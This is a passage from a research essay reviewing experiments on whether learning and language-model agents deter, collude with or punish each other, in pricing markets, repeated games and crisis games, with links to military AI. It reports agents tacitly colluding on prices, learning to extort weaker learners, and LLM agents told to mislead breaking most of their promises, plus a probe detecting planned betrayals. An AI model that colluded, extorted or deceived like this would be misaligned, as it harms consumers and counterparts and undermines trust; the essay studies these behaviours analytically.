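**Changing partners.** When agents from different pairs played each other, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which rules out a strategy that works against any opponent. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop when the agents kept learning. Their agents' profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A threat that works only between two particular agents is still a threat, so this test provides little evidence about whether the original partners deterred each other.

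The search for the best plan is therefore the strongest evidence against deterrence, and the other tests help explain its result. As the agents explore less, they keep visiting the same few rows of their tables and learn almost nothing more about the rest. The starting estimates in the 2020 experiment assumed a rival that prices at random, and the best reply to such a rival in this market is a price of about 1.58. That is close to the 1.54 that looked like punishment, so the price drop may partly be left over from those starting estimates.

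Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents have stopped trying profitable deviations. If so, spreading the same amount of exploration over a larger table should weaken coordination, and it did. The average index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when the agents had 200 possible prices instead of 15.

### Other learning algorithms

When an agent stores its estimates in a table, what it learns about a price of 1.50 doesn't change its estimate for 1.54. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, an algorithm with one neural network that estimates the value of prices and another that chooses them. The algorithm can pick any price in a range, and what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. It can also explore more when the best choice is less clear.

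These agents learned in about 50,000 rounds, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. Their average profit gain was only about 30 percent. Frick froze the agents and forced one to cut its price for one round, as in the 2020 experiment. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests. In those cases the rival answered with a low price, and the two agents then brought prices back up by matching each other's small increases.

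Frick mapped one of these pairs in full. After a small price cut, prices returned to their high level, but after a large one they stayed near the competitive level. This looks more like a threat than anything in the audit, because the larger cut has the worse consequence, but it is a single example.

The 36 percent also needs careful interpretation, because 41 percent of cuts were already unprofitable after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. A seller at the competitive price has nothing to gain from a cut even if nobody punishes it, so an unprofitable cut is evidence of deterrence only when prices are high. Frick therefore also looked at how prices moved after the cut. The profitable cuts earned very little extra. The average gain over all tests was 0.06 percent, but that figure spreads the gain over 100 rounds, so it amounts to about 6 percent of one round's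 profit.

In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025) used deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network. Their agents also earned more than competitive profits, mostly by charging about 60 percent above cost. When the researchers forced one agent down to the competitive price, the other agent cut its price within five rounds in only 2 of 50 runs.

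| Study | Algorithm | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning table | One-round cut | Unprofitable in over 95% of cases |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning table | One-round cut | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning table | Best possible plan | Gained 17.5% on average |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | One-round cut | Unprofitable in 36% of tests |
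| Frick | Soft actor-critic | Same cut for five rounds | 83% of the unprofitable cuts stayed unprofitable |
| Tinoco and colleagues | Deep Q-network | One-round cut | Rival cut its price in 2 of 50 runs |

Frick did not search for the best plan against each agent. The Q-learning agents did far better on the one-round test, but almost all of them failed that harder test, so Frick's 36 percent may overestimate real deterrence. However, a neural network can apply what it has learned to prices it has rarely seen, which the Q-learning tables could not do. Only the harder test would show whether that is enough to deter.

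Some algorithms keep prices high without any threat. Frick also tried proximal policy optimization, another common reinforcement learning method, which reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found prices close to the maximum when two copies of an algorithm called UCB played each other. UCB learns only from its own profits, so it cannot base its price on what the rival has just charged. High profits are therefore weak evidence that algorithms are deterring each other.

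Real competitors would also choose their own software and settings. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that Q-learning agents with different settings had difficulty reaching an outcome in which all of them made more than competitive profits.

### Petrol stations and faster sellers

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, examined German petrol stations. According to Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when only one did. This suggests that the programs affected each other, because if the software had simply been better at setting prices, a station that adopted it alone should presumably have gained too.

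The station data don't show how margins rose. Grondin and colleagues point out that studies of this kind can't separate collusive strategies from better pricing models introduced at the same time. Nor did anyone make a station undercut its neighbor to see what would happen. The timing is also hard to match with the simulations. Margins took a couple of years to rise, and the stations changed their prices about once an hour. At that rate, the simulations' million rounds would take more than a century.

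Speed may also explain high prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology, according to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026). A seller that can always reply before its rival moves again is in effect committed to replying. The slower seller knows this, so it has less reason to compete on price.

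In the two-seller market described earlier, suppose that the slower seller sets its price first and the faster seller then gives its most profitable reply. The slower seller earns the most by charging about 1.64, and the faster one replies with about 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.47. Profit rises from 0.22 to 0.24 for the slower seller and to 0.30 for the faster one.

This kind of commitment is credible because the faster seller only does what is best for it at the time. It doesn't have to lock itself into a response or accept a loss to carry one out. A fast military system could deter attacks in a similar way if its best reply removed most of the benefit of attacking. But the slower seller can let its rival reply because it will still be in business afterward. A military system that expects to lose its weapons in the reply may try to destroy the faster system first.

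### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without long training in the market, and their training data includes accounts of price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed two copies of GPT-4 to maximize long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, each model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and did so again when the researchers repeated the experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2. Prices were lower when the prompt noted that a lower price usually sells more units than when it stressed profit.

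The models sometimes wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their behavior, Fish and colleagues reran early rounds after replacing a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The swap also erased the model's other notes, but that can't explain both effects, because they went in opposite directions.

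This is some of the best evidence that an agent can hold back because it expects retaliation. It also suggests that the agent can get this expectation from human writing, without first going through a price war, although nobody has traced it to particular training data.

The retaliation itself was weak. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, a model lowered its price by about 1 cent on average after its rival lowered its own by 10 cents, and the effect faded over several rounds. In the two-seller market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 gains 0.07 at once and would lose only about 0.03 later from a response of this size. A deep cut might provoke a stronger response than the ordinary price changes behind these averages. If it doesn't, each model was avoiding price cuts to escape a punishment that the other would not have carried out.

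Lee tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. The sellers captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion when all four used Anthropic's Claude, 72 percent with Google's Gemini, and 24 percent with DeepSeek. With OpenAI's GPT they captured none, because their prices usually drifted above the monopoly level.

Claude and Gemini retaliated less as time went on. In the first 30 rounds, they cut their prices after about half of new undercuts. Later, Gemini did so only 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. Some of these undercuts were as small as one cent and may not have been worth a response. But in mixed markets, Claude and DeepSeek exploited Gemini's infrequent retaliation by pricing a few cents below it, and both earned more than Gemini.

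The models' notes did not reliably indicate how collusive their markets were either. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53 percent of rounds and Claude's in 4 percent, yet Claude's markets were far more collusive. Fish and colleagues had found that thoughts of price wars raise prices, so the same words may go with different behavior in different models.

How an owner deploys a model also affects its pricing. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Models that chose a price every round after seeing both sellers' recent prices could keep prices high. Models that saw summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 rounds, moved toward competition. The two arrangements differ in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which differences mattered. But the results do mean that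 an opponent can't predict a model's behavior just from knowing which model it is.

### Stable prices without a threat

Lee's experiment contains a particularly clear case of restraint without deterrence. In 4 of the 20 markets where all the sellers used Gemini, every seller opened at a price of 3.00 and stayed there. This was so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that most customers bought nothing, and each seller earned about 0.03 per round. A seller could have earned 0.54 in the next round by cutting its price to 1.80. Even the competitive outcome would have given it 0.08, more than it was earning, so the threat of a return to competition can't explain why the sellers held back. In their notes, the models described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

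An observer who saw only the prices might have thought the same. A long period without attacks could mean that each side's threat deters the other, but also that both sides keep repeating a high price or have stopped experimenting. A threat that makes every attack unprofitable should still work against an opponent that studies it carefully. But if the opponent has merely never tried the right attack, attacks may begin when its owner retrains or replaces it, or when it can plan several moves ahead.

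A military owner could apply the audit's methods to its own system by freezing a copy and searching for the best attack against it. The owner usually can't do this to the rival's system, so it may not know why the rival is holding back. An adversary that obtained a copy of the owner's system could run the same search to find an attack that would leave it better off.

Sellers can also learn by trial and error because they survive their mistakes. In the 2020 study, a failed price cut lowered the cutter's discounted profits by only a few percent, and the agents had hundreds of thousands of rounds in which to learn. A failed military threat may start a war that destroys one or both systems, leaving no chance to correct the error. Armed systems would therefore have to learn deterrence mostly in simulation, against stand-ins for the real opponent. But the Q-learning agents lost most of their coordination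 when they met a new partner, even one trained in the same way.

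## Do agents trained together learn to deter each other?

Researchers have trained agents together in simulated conflicts for about a decade using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced sequential social dilemmas, games in which cooperating or attacking takes many small moves instead of one. In one game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. The agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce.

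The Coin Game, which researchers still use, is a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. A red agent and a blue agent each get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if one takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can reach, they each average zero points.

### Why independent learners slide into conflict

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 per round to each side and mutual attack 0. An agent that attacks a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. If A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y, A's average payoff is

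2y − x.

An independent or "naive" learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. Raising x, the amount A cooperates, lowers A's payoff whatever B does, so A learns to cooperate less. B does the same with y, and both stop cooperating (x = y = 0). A would gain most from a higher y, but its learning rule ignores A's effect on y. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that A's surroundings aren't fixed, because B is learning too.

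Agents that remember the last round could retaliate, but naive learners seldom learn to. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs on this game with every payoff 2 points lower. With the 2 points added back, as in all the scores below, naive learners averaged 0.02. An agent that starts with a random policy may respond only weakly to the other's moves, so attacking scores higher and both learn to attack.

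### Teaching the other side that attack does not pay

Let c be the probability that A cooperates after B has cooperated, and s the probability that A cooperates after B has attacked. If B cooperates with probability y, its average payoff is

2[cy + s(1 − y)] − y.

Raising y changes B's expected payoff at the rate 2(c − s) − 1, so B learns to cooperate only if c − s is greater than 1/2. A naive learner in A's position lowers both c and s, because cooperating reduces its payoff by 1 in either case.

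In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its own updates to steer what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues did this with a rule called LOLA.

1. A predicts B's next update, assuming that B is a naive learner that takes a step of size η toward a higher payoff.
2. A calculates how a change in its own policy would alter that update.
3. A multiplies this by what it would gain from the change in B, and adds the result to its ordinary update.

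If a and b are single numbers describing the two policies, V is each side's payoff and δ is A's step size, then a changes by

δ [ ∂V_A/∂a + η (∂V_A/∂b)(∂²V_B/∂a∂b) ].

Suppose c, s and y all start at 0.5 and η is 1/4. The ordinary part of the update is −0.5 for both c and s. The extra term for c is 1/4 × 2 × 2 = 1, because A gains 2 for each unit of increase in y, and raising c by one unit increases B's incentive to cooperate by 2. The extra term for s is −1. The totals are +0.5 for c and −1.5 for s, so A learns to reward cooperation and punish attacks. If A also takes steps of 1/4, c − s reaches 0.5 after one update and 0.75 after two, and B begins learning to cooperate.

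The extra shaping term also helps preserve the threat. Once B always cooperates, a naive learner has no attacks to respond to, so it has no incentive to keep s low. The shaping term still favors a low s because it accounts for what B would learn if A became more forgiving.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 and mostly played tit-for-tat, but they could read each other's policy parameters, which rivals would be unlikely to allow. When LOLA agents had this access in the Coin Game, about 80 percent of the coins they took were their own color. When they had to estimate the other's policy from its play, the figure fell to about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from taking coins indiscriminately.

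### Reciprocity or extortion

As with readable programs, a threat that deters can also support extortion. With s = 0 and c = 0.6, c − s is still above 1/2, so B learns to cooperate because it then gets 0.2 per round instead of 0, while A gets 1.4.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an agent that looks further ahead than LOLA. It treats each complete game as one move in a longer game and learns by trial and error which policy to use next while its opponent keeps learning. These are its results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 2 added to the published scores.

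| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have in constant conflict. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between extorting and attacking it, and the learner adapted too slowly to escape. In this game, M-FOS had access to both agents' policies. In the Coin Game it had only the results of past play, yet it still averaged about 44 points while its naive opponent lost about 25. Learning from punishment makes it possible to deter an agent, but it also lets a better learner use punishment to train that agent to submit.

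Two M-FOS agents may have cooperated because neither could gain by extorting the other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that two extortioners hold each other's surplus to zero, so extortion does badly once it becomes common, although it can help cooperation emerge. But extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations, as the systems of two rival governments presumably would.

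Chicken is more dangerous. In Lu and colleagues' version, an agent that drives straight while its opponent swerves gains 1, and each agent loses 100 in a collision. LOLA agents drove straight to teach their opponents to swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a more consistent version of the method, calls LOLA "arrogant" because it assumes that it can shape its opponent without being shaped in return. The result resembles a commitment race, although nobody programmed either agent to commit.

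### Working out the opponent during play

Opponent shaping requires an opponent that keeps learning, but an owner may freeze a military system before deploying it. A frozen agent can still adapt if its policy depends on the full history of the encounter.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind in 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

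The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, but in two control experiments they ended in mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents. In the other, they identified the opponent at the start of each game. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't have to learn from the opponent's behavior, so that behavior has less influence on it.

Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages, first training an agent only against the simple opponents. It learned to identify each one and find the best response within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, and with one of the two training algorithms averaged about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have gotten from mutual cooperation. When two extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative, but with that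 same algorithm some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on their random starting points.

Before their policies settled in training, the agents often attacked simple opponents that did not play something like tit-for-tat. They tried to extort other learning agents early in a game and cooperated more later. This is some of the clearest evidence of learned deterrence between machines, because the agents held back from opponents that retaliated and exploited those that didn't, although they learned which opponents would retaliate partly by attacking them.

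Other researchers are trying to shape opponents with less information. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets an opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters, which is closer to what a deterrent threat does. The method improved behavior in some controlled games, but in richer games with hidden roles its results depended on how well the agent estimated the value of its position.

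Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to discover an update rule that uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience, including the opponent's observed moves. The rule had the best average score in a tournament that included methods with access to opponents' policies. It also did best when playing against itself, but this is weaker evidence that selfish agents learn restraint. During self-play training, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the pair's average payoff, which directly rewards cooperation.

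### Agents that can punish

Retaliating in the prisoner's dilemma brings the player no extra loss, but military retaliation usually harms the defender too. Games in which punishment is a separate action that lowers the punisher's own payoff are therefore a closer comparison.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* is an early proposal to program some agents to punish cheaters. In its model, agents meet at random and get 2 each if both follow a rule. A cheater gets 10 from an ordinary rule-follower and −5 from a punisher. Cheating therefore gains 8 or loses 7 compared with following the rule, so to deter it, punishers must make up more than 8/15, or 53 percent, of the agents that a cheater might meet. This is the same threshold as G / (G + L), with G = 8 and L = 7. The model assumes that every agent knows about the punishers, so a rational agent can be deterred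 without first being punished, unlike an agent that learns only from rewards.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studied populations of learning agents that could punish their own partners, punish on behalf of others, or both. Direct punishment promoted cooperation, especially when agents also had reputations and could choose their partners. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most. But populations that used only direct punishment earned significantly more, so the losses from enforcing cooperation can exceed its benefits. Two armed rivals would also have trouble using all of these mechanisms, since they can't choose other opponents and may have no third party to help.

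*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, APC. Each agent trains a network to recognize which of another agent's possible moves would hurt it most. The agent fines others for making such moves, with larger fines for more harmful ones. The punisher loses as much as the offender. If fines don't reduce the offenses, the agent punishes less often.

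Tang and colleagues tested APC in the Coin Game and three larger games:

- **Snowdrift:** four agents share the benefit of clearing snow, but only the one that clears it pays the cost.
- **Stag hunt:** four agents can hunt hares alone or cooperate to hunt stags, which are worth more.
- **Foraging:** some of the twelve agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1.

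APC was compared with seven other methods. Four were general learning methods, including LOLA, with an added option to punish, and three were designed around punishment. APC learned fastest in the Coin Game, where most of the others never learned to punish effectively. With one of the three methods designed around punishment, both agents ended up punishing every move and never learned to collect coins. In Foraging, only APC stopped the agents from taking the forbidden berries.

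The table shows the agents' combined reward when Tang and colleagues removed parts of the method.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained recognition network | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| No reduction when fines fail | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Recognizing an offense was essential. Punishing less after punishment had failed made almost no difference among APC agents, which learned to avoid fines anyway, but it saved money against opponents that never changed their behavior.

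Under the published formula, an APC agent punishes only about 11 percent of the offenses it recognizes from a steady offender by the eleventh period of play. A stubborn attacker can therefore train the agent to stop punishing it, which may give opponents a reason to hold out. Tang and colleagues tested opponents that always defected, but none that defected in order to make the agent stop punishing them.

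The experiment is better evidence that agents can learn to be deterred than that they can learn to deter. APC agents learn which moves are harmful, but a fixed formula sets when and how hard they punish. The threat is credible because the designers built it in. One of the other methods had a separate network that learned whom to punish, and it failed in the Coin Game even though it was trained to maximize the group's reward.

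### Learning to make commitments

Agents might do better if they could bind themselves to a plan. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes its next action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The environment carries out the plan if every agent commits; otherwise, they all act freely. Unlike the readable programs discussed earlier, these agents don't have to reveal their whole strategies.

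In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. They also learned to reject plans in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected. In a harder game, where no single-round agreement could benefit both, they committed to several rounds at once and took turns making the sacrifice. Independent learners without the commitment procedure ended in mutual defection.

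But the agents that had learned to commit also attacked when no agreement was in force. They had learned to use an enforcement system, but not to restrain themselves without one. Like the token game, the method needs a channel between the machines and something to enforce the plan.

### Does restraint survive a new opponent?

Pricing agents lost most of their coordination when paired with new partners, but each had trained with only one partner. Weis and colleagues trained agents against a wide range of simple strategies, and those agents adapted quickly when tested against particular ones. Training against varied opponents therefore seems to help agents adapt to a new one, at least when it resembles an opponent from training.

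Language models can play with a new partner without being trained on the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could coordinate with partners they had no agreement with. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Since they haven't agreed on what the light means, she should remove the wall.

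Most of the models tested used the light too often. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that either meaning would be arbitrary but still used "on" for a cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean a dog and described this as the natural convention. Hayler and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast more widely, and both had high failure rates in seven of nine tasks. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

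A warning shot has the same problem as the light if the other side has never learned what it means. Actual punishment hurts whether or not the target understands it, but the target may still not know which act provoked it. Hayler and colleagues got the models to remove the wall consistently by giving both a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions. Independent developers would have to agree on such a rule in advance, which is easier for partners than for enemies.

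All nine tasks were fully cooperative, so both players gained from being understood. In a conflict, an opponent may gain by misleading the other side, for example by making a weak system look ready to retaliate. I therefore expect strangers to do worse in a conflict than in these tests.

### Attacks that prevent retaliation

In nearly all of these games, an agent that suffers an attack can answer it in the next round. A military attacker may try to destroy the defender's ability to answer. To add this to the prisoner's dilemma used above, let D be the probability that a first attack disarms the other side for good. If it works, the attacker gets 2 in every later round. If it fails, both sides get 0 from then on. With discount factor δ, peace is worth at least as much as attacking when

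D ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

At a discount factor of δ = 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used, deterrence fails once a strike has more than a 48 percent chance of disarming the defender. Patience helps deterrence in the ordinary repeated game, but here it can't raise the limit above 50 percent, because a patient attacker also values the many later rounds in which the defender will be helpless.

The games described here include only parts of this problem. The beam in Leibo's apple game removes an opponent only temporarily. Damage in Foraging lasts for the rest of the game, but it affects the berries, not the other agents' ability to punish.

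Even if a game included a disarming strike, what the agents learned would depend on how accurately the simulator modeled the strike. If the simulator gave a first strike a 60 percent chance of success when the real chance was 40 percent, a well-trained agent would learn to attack an opponent that should have deterred it.

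## What happens when language-model agents cannot talk?

A language model can play a conflict game from a written description, without first being trained on it. Researchers can therefore run the same game with and without messages between the players and measure the difference. The messages in these experiments are cheap talk, meaning that sending them has no direct effect on payoffs and players don't have to do what they say.

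### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same model choose in each period whether to attack or wait. The best outcome for each agent was attacking while the other waited, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while waiting. Any attack ended the game, so neither agent could retaliate, and an attacker gave up only the peaceful periods that might have followed. The game is therefore a better test of crisis stability than of deterrence by punishment.

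Every game lasted at most 10 periods, but the agents knew this in only one of the four conditions. Chupilkin ran 20 games per model in each condition. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war.

| Model | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, messages | Three agents, no messages | Two agents, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
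| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 30 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| All models | 65 | 42.5 | 81.3 | 100 |

When the agents knew which period was last, they often reasoned backward from it, as in the earlier argument about systems with a known retirement date. Most of them attacked immediately, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period.

Part of the increase with three agents is arithmetic, because one attacker is enough to start a war. If each agent had attacked as often as it did in pairs, a third agent would have raised the overall rate from 65 to about 71 percent. Most of the remaining 10 points came from Sonnet, which never attacked when it faced one opponent but sometimes did when it faced two.

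### Fewer wars before anyone had read a message

There were 52 wars without messages and 34 with them, so messages seem to have prevented about a third of the wars. The timing is puzzling, though, because all but one of the wars in each group began in the first period. Messages went into a shared log that the agents could read only from the next period on, so no agent had read anything from the other side when it attacked or held back in the first period.

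The messages that did arrive could have prevented little conflict, since 28 of the 29 games that got through the first period peacefully without messages stayed peaceful to the end. With messages, 46 of 47 such games did.

Simultaneous attacks also fell, from 27 without messages to 7 with them, and Chupilkin infers that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But two agents that each attack less often will also attack together less often, which accounts for much of the fall. If the agents decided independently, the war rates in the table would imply about 26 simultaneous attacks without messages and 12 with them.

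The agents may have waited because they expected to communicate later. An agent that can reassure its opponent in the next period has a better chance of a long peace, so it has more to lose by attacking now. If this explanation is right, a channel can calm a crisis before anyone uses it. But the instructions for the games with messages may also have made the game sound more like a negotiation, which could have changed the models' behavior even if no message ever arrived.

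The paper's annex prints only the prompt for the games without messages. Even in those games, each agent has to give a message along with its action and reasoning, and the prompt does not include a warning that nobody else will see the message. Some of these agents may therefore have thought they were communicating, which would make the measured effect of the channel too small. Without the prompt for the games with messages, readers cannot tell which words changed between the conditions. A version in which the agents expect messages but never receive any would help to separate the explanations.

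Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, avoided the timing problem by showing each agent the other's message before every move, including the first. Four small models played 19,200 ten-round games of several kinds. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose from 42 to 72 percent of rounds.

Without messages, two of the models, Qwen and Granite, usually changed their action every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages largely stopped this switching, which accounts for much of the average improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's cooperation rose by 47 percentage points and Granite's by 27, but Falcon's and Gemma's rose by only about 10.

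Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games with other text in place of the opponent's latest message. A few irrelevant facts, such as the color of the sky, made Falcon's choices about as steady as a real message did, and had more than half of a real message's steadying effect on Qwen. When the same facts appeared as a message from the opponent, all four models became less steady. Extra words in a prompt can change a model's choices even when they contain no information about its opponent, so a prompt effect in Chupilkin's experiment is quite plausible.

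### Getting back to peace

Agents have more use for a communication channel when their moves can go wrong. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which a random error reversed each move 10 percent of the time. The agents knew that such errors could happen. They all ran on the same small model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

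The paper describes one game without messages. The agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected on purpose to see how the other would respond. Their moves then stopped matching, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents also defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and in round 18 they did.

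These are single games, and the breakdown in the game without messages began with a deliberate test, not an error. But the averages show the same pattern. After mutual defection, agents with no special instructions about honesty returned to cooperation 9 percent of the time without messages and 22 percent of the time with them. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 5 to 14 percent and 18 to 27 percent, do not overlap.

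An agent that returns to cooperation alone gets nothing in that round, so it matters whether both return together. If two silent agents each return 9 percent of the time and decide independently, both return in the same round less than 1 percent of the time. Agents that can talk can announce their next move, which makes it easier to return together.

Language-model agents can cooperate without talking. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma without messages or random errors, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models. Most of the opponents were simple programs such as tit-for-tat. The last tournament included three language models, a program that estimated its opponent's strategy, and one that moved at random. All three models cooperated in more than 92 percent of their moves.

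The table shows how often the models cooperated right after a bad round. In these tournaments, each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last.

| Model | Opponents | After being exploited | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly simple programs | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly simple programs | 16% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly language models | 9% | 15% |
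| GPT-4o mini | Mostly language models | 47% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly language models | 63% | 40% |

After mutual defection, Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation more often without messages than Gemma did with them. The two experiments used different opponents and error rates, but the choice of model may matter as much as whether the agents can exchange messages.

If the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, the limit on forgiveness from the earlier calculation for generous tit-for-tat is about 26 percent of attacks. Gemini stayed well below that limit, but Claude 3 Haiku was far above it, so an opponent could probably have profited by attacking it now and then, unless repeated attacks made it less forgiving.

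In another tournament, each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last. This makes δ only 0.25, half of what a permanent trigger strategy needs to deter defection. Gemini cooperated in 2 percent of its moves, which is consistent with this calculation. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent, and the simulated competition eliminated it. Like some of the pricing agents, it cooperated even though it faced no threat that could have deterred it from defecting. Gemini's adjustment also depended on having the chance of another round in its prompt. Rival military systems would have to guess that chance.

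These models are small and old by current standards, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The differences between the models are therefore better evidence that silent agents vary in their behavior than evidence of how any current model would behave.

### When one side lies

Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some agents that they could consider misleading their opponents. These agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke about 1 percent. A neutral agent's message removed about half a bit of uncertainty about its next move (one bit would settle an even choice between two moves). A deceptive agent's message removed only 0.02 bits, because deceptive agents usually promised to cooperate whatever they were about to do.

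In the prisoner's dilemma, the victims could respond by defecting, and both sides ended up worse off. In simulated competition between the different types of agent, deceptive agents died out if messages were allowed but sometimes survived without them.

Lying worked much better in a four-player game in which each player could harvest apples or clean up pollution that would otherwise destroy the apple supply. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested. The others could not keep a cheater from the apples without letting the supply collapse for everyone.

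Honest agents can also suffer from announcing good intentions. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models contributed to a shared fund and could then pay to punish each other. At the standard rate of return, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens. The researchers report that agents who signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the fund paid a much higher return, messages raised both contributions and earnings.

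A model's internal activity might reveal a lie that is not apparent from its words. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma's internal activity that perfectly separated the deceptive agents' planned betrayals from promises they meant to keep. A classifier that read the agents' private reasoning did no better than chance. However, the researchers recorded the activity as the model was stating its chosen action, when the decision was already present, so the result does not show that an opponent could detect a betrayal early enough to respond.

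### Would two models see the same red line?

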